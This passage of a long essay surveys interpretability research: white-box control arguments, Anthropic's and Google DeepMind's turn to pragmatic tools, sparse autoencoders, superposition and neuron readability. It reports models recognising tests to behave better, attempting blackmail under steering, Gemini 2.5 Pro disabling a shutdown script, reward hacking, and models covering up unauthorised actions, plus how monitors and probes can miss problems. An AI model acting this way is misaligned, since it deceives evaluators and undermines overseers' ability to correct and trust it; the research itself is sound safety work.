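A bad plan might also lower the loss. Sam Marks, an AI researcher who commented on the joint essay, agreed that developers have white-box access to a network, control what it experiences and can test different methods, all advantages they don't have with humans. But people reward a model for answers that look good to them. If an answer with a subtle error earns a higher rating than an honest one, gradient descent will strengthen whatever produced the error. He also imagined a model that knows its evaluators press a "thumbs-up" button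 when they are happy. During training, the button press and the happiness always occur together, so the model could come to value either one.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the possibility of AI that works like a brain, raised another objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). He pointed out that a person can keep a secret desire through years and millions of thoughts. He suspects that brains adjust desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent, and that future AI may do the same. Such an AI would also keep changing as it learned, so the results of yesterday's experiments might no longer apply after it read the morning newspaper.

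Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay that her argument doesn't depend on AI resembling today's language models. Researchers could let copies of the AI learn in different environments and test how they change. They could also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. Her answer about the experiments is good if the test environments resemble the ones the AI will encounter later. Her reply doesn't help much with Marks's worry, because a developer has to notice a problem before deciding to restore an earlier version.

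### What the name hides

Much of the argument was about the words "white box". Belrose had written that developers can analyse and manipulate networks however they want "at essentially no cost". One commenter thought this was absurd, and compared a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. The commenter argued that a person walking past a bin with a suitcase of money inside could take the money at no cost, but only if they knew it was there. The commenter also imagined giving a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code, which machines can run but people can hardly read. The engineer could see every bit and step through the program, but would probably still call it closer to a black box.

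Belrose answered that running gradient descent is the easy part and is enough to make AI safe, and that interpretability is "icing on the cake". Nobody can calculate which bits of a compiled program to flip to improve its behaviour, but a developer can compute a useful change to all of a network's weights, even if there are a trillion of them. If the developer suspected that the old behaviour survived underneath, they could have the improved network write new training data and train another network from scratch on it.

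The commenter accepted this but said that being easy to change is different from being easy to understand. A sealed box with many knobs is still a black box. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but its mechanism, a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, is easy to understand.

Byrnes proposed that both sides stop using the terms and agree on two facts. First, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably says "apple" rather than "banana" after a certain prompt, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in low air pressure could find the reason much sooner. Second, researchers can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which they can't do even with a mouse's brain. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, doubted the first. He expected researchers to have rigorous tools for such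 questions within ten years, as long as developers didn't switch to completely different kinds of model.

Belrose and Pope's argument holds as a claim about control. Developers can measure anything in a network, change it in a calculated direction and test the result on as many copies as they like. This gives them large advantages over anyone trying to influence a human being. Soares also calls access to the weights a reason for hope, though he thinks interpretability research will make AI more powerful before making it safe. But a calculated change improves only what developers have chosen to measure, and access alone doesn't show them what they have failed to measure.

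### Does building a system mean understanding it?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks: Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) of Radboud University reject talk of black boxes for a different reason. Mysterianism is the view that people cannot understand the human mind, and the researchers think it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say the same of a machine. They argue that people know the mechanism of neural networks because people designed and built them, and that people also know what each network is for and which function it is supposed to approximate. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but experts understand pendulums and databases without being able to predict everything those will do.

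A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows what they mean. Physicists understand it and know its short equations completely, even though the slightest difference in how it starts leads to a very different motion. Guest and colleagues think companies use the word "understanding" loosely because a mysterious product is easier to sell.

They also point out that a single neuron with a sigmoid, such as the one that rated a film review, does the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard and well-understood statistical method. They see no reason why people who understand one such neuron would stop understanding when there are thousands. On this view, people understand the network's calculations but not the data it has compressed.

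Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, writes that language models are complex but not inherently mysterious, because people know that they work by statistical optimisation of the next piece of text. He uses this to argue against calling them intelligent, and accepts that retracing the steps behind an output can be difficult. According to *The Black Box Myth*, an undated essay on how the AI industry uses uncertainty, we know that models write what they do because of the data, but we don't know the precise mechanism.

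The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between describing a system by the task it performs, by the method it uses, and by the physical parts that carry out the method. Guest and colleagues are right that people know the task and the parts of a neural network, but mechanistic interpretability studies the method.

The method a system uses can matter a great deal. Suppose someone has to beat a chess program. They know that its goal is to win, and they have the computer in front of them, but it would help much more to know how the program chooses its moves. If it looks only three moves ahead, they could prepare a threat that takes four. If it has only memorised positions, they could win by playing unusual moves until the game reaches positions it hasn't memorised. A program with either weakness could perform the same task on the same computer.

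Understanding one neuron is not enough to understand a network of them. Three neurons can compute "exclusive or", which one neuron can't. A large enough network can approximate practically any function, so someone who knows only how its units work knows almost nothing about which function it computes. Similarly, physicists knew how individual particles collide before they worked out what this implies for a gas, and most people would say they learned something by working it out.

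Even if a network only stores compressed data, we still need to ask how it compresses them. A chess network might reduce each position to a count of the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. It would then give the same score to any two positions with the same pieces, even if one side was about to be checkmated. Someone with all the training games could not tell from them whether the network had compressed them this way.

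Guest and colleagues have a stronger case against inferring from "we don't know how it works" that "it may be conscious" or "nobody can be held responsible for it". Not knowing how a machine works is an ordinary gap in knowledge, which research can reduce.

### Mathematical theories of large networks

Beisbart's example of temperature and pressure suggests a third defense of the position. Perhaps mathematicians can find similar quantities that describe a network without tracking each of its weights. In their textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin attempt this with methods from physics. Some readers have offered the book as an answer to Yudkowsky's complaint about inscrutable matrices.

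The theory is not about one trained network. It considers all the networks that would result from different random starting values, and calculates what they have in common and how much they vary. One of its main tools is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes the output for another. For two inputs x and x′, one takes the slope of the output with respect to each parameter at x, multiplies it by the same slope at x′, and adds up the products:

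K(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

The neuron that rated a film review is small enough to check by hand. Let f be its weighted sum plus the bias, before the sigmoid. The slope of f for each weight is that weight's input, and the slope for the bias is 1. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the kernel of the review with itself is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.62. The neuron's output was about 0.295 too low, so with a learning rate of 1, f should rise by 0.295 × 1.62, or about 0.48, from 0.87 to 1.35. The sigmoid turns 1.35 into 0.79, which matches the result of training.

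The kernel also applies to reviews that the neuron was not trained on. For a second review with inputs 0, 0 and 1, the kernel with the first review is 0.1 + 1, or 1.1. Training on the first review will therefore raise the second review's sum by about 0.32.

In a network whose layers are extremely wide, the kernel hardly changes during training, so mathematicians can calculate what the network will learn without training it. Unlike useful networks, however, such a network doesn't develop new features, so Roberts, Yaida and Hanin calculate corrections for layers of realistic width. Their results explain how networks form internal representations, and how the starting values and the learning algorithm affect errors on new data. The book covers fairly simple types of network. The same methods should apply to the type behind today's language models, but that will take much more calculation.

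This is real progress in explaining why training works at all, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint. A critic of the argument gave the example of GPT-3 saying that the capital of Switzerland is Geneva, when it is Bern. A theory about all the networks that training might produce wouldn't let anyone determine from the weights whether the model is mistaken or pretending not to know, just as knowing a room's temperature doesn't let anyone locate a particular molecule.

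The argument's defender agreed in reply that detecting lies is probably very hard, and suggested measuring surprise, meaning how low a probability the model assigns to a text. A model that has learned a fact should not assign a low probability to a statement of it. But a low probability might reflect the wording rather than the fact, and researchers would have to separate the two. They would have to do this for the particular model they were studying, with experiments such as activation patching, rather than for networks in general.

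### What records can establish

Training data can also help explain why a model names Geneva as the Swiss capital. If Geneva appears as the capital in thousands of places in the data, the model is probably mistaken. If Bern nearly always appears instead, a simple mistake is less likely. Someone can check this without looking at the weights, so documentation can tell people a lot about where a network came from even if nobody can read the network itself.

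Developers keep several kinds of records. A training log lists the loss and settings at each step, along with any crashes and restarts. Data records show where the training data came from, how developers filtered it and, ideally, the order in which the model was trained on it. A model card is a short document that comes with a model and describes its training, intended uses and test results. A system card is usually longer and covers a product's safeguards and the tests for dangerous behaviour.

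Good records would have helped in several of the cases above. A hospital would have had warning about the pneumonia model if someone had noted that doctors gave patients with asthma more aggressive treatment. With a list of inputs, the bank's auditor would have known that the algorithm received old addresses. Records can also show whether a model was trained on a test's questions. If it was, a high score may mean only that the model memorized the answers.

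But records of training don't identify the mechanism that training produced. Two networks trained on the three rows of the truth table where "exclusive or" and "or" agree would have identical data records, even if one had learned "exclusive or" and the other "or". A model card can list only the tests that someone thought of, so both networks would have the same card if nobody tested the fourth row.

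How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on what its developer releases. OLMo, a series of language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is close to the ideal. The institute publishes the parameters, training data, code, logs and hundreds of checkpoints, and for some versions anyone can look up which texts the model was trained on at a given step. It also offers a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that passage, but confirming that it did would require an experiment, such as retraining the model without the passage.

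Very few developers publish this much. Many Chinese companies and some American ones release their models' weights, which lets outsiders do ablation and patching but not study how training went. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

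The broadest comparison of companies is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It gives thirteen companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their main model, from the sources of its data to how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, whose designers replaced many questions in 2025 and made others stricter. But some companies did stop publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

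*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens after release, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. DeepSeek scored 32 on the index and Alibaba 26, although both publish their models' parameters.

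Most companies publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that these often don't explain the methods well enough for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

The index counts only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still have the records. OpenAI's engineers, for example, can look at training data that people outside the company can't see. A company could also get a perfect score without anyone understanding its model, because none of the 100 questions is about whether somebody can explain how the model reaches its answers.

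## The case for partial understanding aimed at particular problems

After years of pursuing a more ambitious goal, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now think partial understanding can answer particular safety questions, such as whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. They accept that nobody will fully explain a large network soon, even with complete access to it.

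### A "brain scan" by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hoped for something larger, a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems in an advanced model, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, scanning the model, changing its training, and scanning it again to see whether the change had worked.

He wanted to look inside models because deceit is the behaviour that outside tests are worst at finding. He compares these tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because you might learn something from the answer but couldn't rely on it.

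Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei himself bet that a true "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and AI's capabilities. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

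Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

But the essay also contains an argument for partial understanding. In an experiment at Anthropic, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The blue teams only had to identify one flaw, so they could leave the rest of the model unexplained.

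### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant error, which showed no sign of going away. Models also compensated when researchers switched off a part, which made experiments hard to interpret. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning, choosing them partly at random, and use other software as it works. Even a perfect account of how it chooses one word would leave most of that process unexplained.

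The team could also study more interesting behaviour in newer models, which sometimes recognised tests, cheated on tasks or seemed to scheme. Researchers had previously only speculated about such behaviour. The team also thought there was a real chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to five years, and wanted research that would be useful by then.

Nanda has been blunter in interviews. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he can't see researchers understanding enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees some people want.

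The team mainly cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. For months the researchers made the autoencoders more accurate without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. They learned more once they tried to use them. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the autoencoders were good at suggesting what might be happening in a model, but did worse than much simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

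The team's favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations or subtracting it from them. To find the list, they compared the activations for a pair of prompts, along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user":

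v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then subtracted v from the model's activations during the alignment tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

Lindsey's team did this without knowing how the model recognised tests. However, the 8% does not directly measure how the model treats real users. The true rate could be higher, because the steering only partly solved the problem, or lower, because tampering with a network's activations might itself cause misbehaviour. Google DeepMind adds that some steering vectors led the model to attempt blackmail, while several others stopped it from mentioning tests without having that effect. The result therefore depends on the choice of vector, and researchers can't simply pick whichever one produces the most misbehaviour.

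### Simple tools first

Nanda's team recommends that researchers choose a goal for future systems, such as preventing models from acting differently when they are being tested. They should then find a task on today's models that measures progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods before building anything new. These methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and training a linear probe.

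A linear probe is a single neuron, like the one that rated a film review, whose inputs are another network's activations. To build a lie detector, researchers would record the activations in one layer while a model reads or writes many statements, label each statement as honest or dishonest, and train the probe to predict the label. If the layer has 5,000 activations, the probe has 5,000 weights and a bias. Running it takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires an experiment such as activation patching.

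A probe can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. Nanda's team imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that deceives people strategically. Researchers should therefore try the probe on different kinds of data and keep checking that the test still measures what they care about.

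Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is getting a high score by cheating. Companies may want such probes for everyday monitoring.

The choice of comparison can change how useful a tool looks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. With only the keyword search for comparison, the neurons would have looked like the best method. Their advantage over the classifiers is that they need no labelled examples, so they could help with a problem for which nobody has collected any.

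Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, but its instructions warned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt to survive. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. That instruction probably wouldn't have worked so easily if the model had been trying to keep itself running, so the result is good evidence that confusion caused the behaviour, at least in that experiment.

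The measurable test can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a language model with a version that had received extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the trained model went back to reconsider. The original model could continue quite well when given the "Wait". Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that the original model could already reconsider, and that training had mostly taught it when to do so. They tested this by having the original model write while the trained one only signalled when to go back. This combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. They learned something important about what the extra training had changed, although they couldn't fully explain either model.

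### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It monitors models for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning, and looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research, including on how models generalise from their training.

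One reason is that Anthropic has incidents to investigate. Its models and those of other companies have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain an incident like this, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led to the decision.

Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Nanda's team learned almost the opposite from the shutdown experiment, where reading the written reasoning was enough. Their advice is still compatible with Lindsey's, since they also recommend more complicated tools when simple ones fail, but if Lindsey is right, the simple ones will fail more often. Anthropic is already using tools that translate activations into text, such as the one that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni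 and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With 2027 a few weeks away, the company is well short of the goal in Amodei's essay.

### Problems nobody thought to look for

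The most serious objection to this approach is that a narrow tool detects only what it was built to detect. The bank's auditor could have trained a probe to detect whether the network was using an applicant's race, but not a form of unfairness that nobody had thought of. A complete explanation of the network would have covered both.

Using several tools helps less when they tend to miss the same problems. Suppose a developer has three monitors, and each misses one in five of the problems it is designed to catch. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given problem only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if nobody foresaw a problem, none of the monitors will have been trained on examples of it, and all three may miss it nearly every time.

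The pragmatists reply that some of their tools can find things nobody was looking for. While using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found features that seemed to show whether a model recognised the person or thing it was asked about. Steering a model with these features could make it invent answers where it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Nanda's team also read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training to see what they would find, and discovered that the model sometimes expressed frustration, in one case writing "My trust in reality is fading".

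Experiments like the one with red and blue teams can measure how often investigators find a flaw that nobody has described to them, which is better evidence than a test of a single detector. But people chose and planted those flaws, so the success rate may not apply to flaws that arise by accident in training.

These replies show that partial methods can turn up surprises, but not that they can ever rule out other problems. Nanda accepts this and calls interpretability "not a silver bullet" but one of several ways to reduce risk. Whether that is enough depends largely on Soares's question about second chances, because a monitor that catches most problems is much less useful if developers can't recover from the first one it misses.

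### Did they retreat too early?

Other critics think the teams gave up on understanding too soon. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine that, before they had their theories, Newton or Darwin had to predict how those theories would change the world and consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. The commenter thinks much of AI safety research has stopped trying to make discoveries like theirs.

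Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people don't believe we must understand intelligence from first principles to survive. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research has sometimes been very fruitful, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. They think some researchers should pursue it, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. Their rule is to check after about two weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere, and then either continue or try another approach to the same problem.

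One of Google DeepMind's own examples shows why the rule might be too strict. A project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers experimented for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this character. They could then test whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a measurable task.

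*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, gives examples of discoveries that later proved useful. One is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. This discovery led to better designs for another type of language model. It supports the case for curiosity, but it is also the kind of example Soares's argument about capabilities lacked.

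*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the comparison with simpler tools. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and researchers who do it must still compete with methods that don't require it. The projects that survive will be those with the best scores, whether or not anyone understood more. Nanda's team answers in part that a project aimed at understanding can be judged by whether its predictions come true, as Venhoff and Arcuschin's was. Beating other methods is less important in such cases, but a team with limited time may still prefer projects with an obvious use.

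The most direct challenge is that the teams overestimated how hard the original task is. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in their neurons. He worked on some of that evidence with Chris Olah. He now thinks that people can study neurons directly and that the prospects for understanding whole networks are much better than he had feared.

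If Cammarata is right, he has removed one of the obstacles that Nanda's team listed, but not the others. Researchers who could read every neuron would still have to explain how a model uses them over thousands of words of reasoning, and account for parts of the model that compensate for each other. The team wrote that it couldn't rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed, and that it would welcome any complex method shown to work on a practical task. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons with trained classifiers is an early test of that kind.

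## Whether individual neurons have readable meanings

Cammarata thinks he has removed the obstacle of superposition. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, most neurons must help to represent several features, so nobody can understand the neurons one at a time. He thinks superposition is rare, and that researchers can usually look at a neuron and say what it does.

If each neuron had a readable meaning, researchers could name the parts of a network, but they would still have to explain how the parts produce an answer. In the "exclusive or" network, "both inputs are on" is a good name for the second hidden neuron, but it doesn't explain how the output neuron uses that information. A language model can have more than a million neurons, so getting from names to an explanation takes much more work.

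### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them. The networks arranged the features in regular shapes, such as triangles, tetrahedrons and pentagons, and the pentagon is simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The network could store two features by giving each its own neuron. It can store five by giving each a direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with 72 degrees between neighbouring arrows. When only one feature is present, the activations are the coordinates of its arrow's tip. When several are present, the network adds the coordinates of their tips.

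A later neuron that detects A multiplies each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of A's arrow and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading is 1. If only a neighbour of A is present, the reading is cos 72°, or about 0.31. If only one of the other two features is present, it is cos 144°, or about −0.81.

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | Reading for D | Reading for E |
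|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the later neurons have a bias of −0.35 and use ReLU, they output 0 for any reading below 0.35. Their outputs are then correct for the first two rows of the table. But when A and C are present, only the neuron for B responds, even though B is absent.

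Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. If each of the five is present independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in about one input in 1,000. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81% of them. Most features of text, such as being about chess openings or written in Hebrew, are rare.

Large layers have much more room. If a layer's state is a list of 4,096 numbers, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 1/64, so the layer can hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up when many features are present at once. With 100 others present, it typically reaches about 0.16 of the feature's own strength, and with 4,096 it is as strong as the feature itself.

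A researcher who studied only the neuron for the horizontal coordinate would find it confusing. Its activation is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D, so it responds to all five features. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons like this one, but such neurons can also arise without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. If the network stored only two features, but along the diagonals of the plane rather than its axes, both neurons would respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

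Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they cost

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, x, and turns them into a longer list of candidate features, f, most of which are 0. It then uses the list to rebuild the activations:

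f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the rest is a penalty for using features. Researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight.

In the pentagon, an autoencoder could rebuild the point for A exactly by using either A at a strength of 1 or both of A's neighbours at a strength of about 1.62 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty is lower for A. The autoencoder makes the same mistake as the network when A and C are active together. Their combined coordinates are the same as those of B at a strength of 0.62, so the autoencoder uses B, which has the lower penalty.

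*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. The researchers looked for more features than neurons because they believed the layer used superposition, and they found more than 4,000, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

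However, the features leave out some information, and researchers can measure how much this matters by replacing a model's activations with the ones rebuilt from the features and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse.

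Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the change in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model needs far more training to make the same improvement when its loss is already low. Nanda broadly agreed, but said it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

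*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions other problems. An autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not respond to "snake" because a feature for snakes already covers it. The name "begins with S" would then be wrong, and a researcher could easily miss the error.

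Arora and colleagues add that methods trained on labelled examples often do better in practice. Potts makes a similar criticism in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to some lyrics about the field, writing that autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. These results fit Google DeepMind's experience with autoencoders.

Autoencoders also depend on the assumption that a feature is a direction whose meaning stays the same when it gets stronger or when another feature is added. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports exceptions. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. He was looking for such vectors, and they may be unlike anything a model normally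 produces. He accepts that linear probes and steering work well, but advises researchers to test what each change to a model does instead of relying on the assumption.

### The cat, the car and the V

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because interpreting individual neurons had seemed hopeless. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to InceptionV1, an early image classifier that had provided much of the evidence for this view. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about his essay, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. One can test this by checking whether the neuron responds to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars.

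Another piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread out into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He has never seen another such circuit and knows of nobody who has published one.

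Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements engineers have since made to deep network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were. He concludes that the old design had prevented the later layers from learning properly.

The superposition hypothesis implies that a smaller network should mix more unrelated features, because it has less room. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons of a small version instead covered broader categories. It had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. This is good evidence against superposition in this network's neurons, although an image classifier has a much narrower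 task than a language model.

### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons in the small networks above have only a positive pole. But in most recent language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums, puts one through a function that acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The activation is close to 0 when the gate is closed, and can be strongly positive or strongly negative when the gate is open, depending on the other sum.

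Every layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each neuron has its own fixed list of numbers, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. The activation's sign matters because a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one would.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, but only through its negative activations. It does this both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, and someone who looked only at the two inputs might think they had nothing in common, even though the neuron's output is the same for both.

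Counting poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) gives a higher share with one main job than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two sides of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job on each side. Those two jobs may also be unrelated. For example, a neuron may respond to French text on its positive side and to chess on its negative side. Each pole has one main job, but most people would call the neuron polysemantic.

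Cammarata says that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but counting its weaker activations adds related subjects, such as other voyages and steam engines. An auditor must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In smaller samples examined more closely, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons did not respond to arbitrary mixtures of things when he considered only strong activations. He regards any single score as a rough guide, and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a number.

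In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the evaluator could not form any hypothesis about it. The earlier projects studied older models with weaker tools and different scoring, so the difference does not show that neurons became fifty times as readable.

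Other researchers have found neurons with several meanings in recent models. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to group the texts that activate a neuron and explain each group separately. One neuron had a group for expressing causes and another for using prepositions. These could be separate meanings, but they could also be one, since many phrases that express a cause, such as "because of" and "due to", contain a preposition. Cammarata thinks the meanings in most remaining mixtures are related like this and arise as a neuron extends its meaning during training, for instance from "diy" to "do it yourself".

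Shone and Dunlap avoid some of these judgements by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream on a particular occasion. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, the neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still do different things on different occasions. That matters more to someone who wants one name for the neuron than to someone explaining a single answer.

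### How many neurons does a model need?

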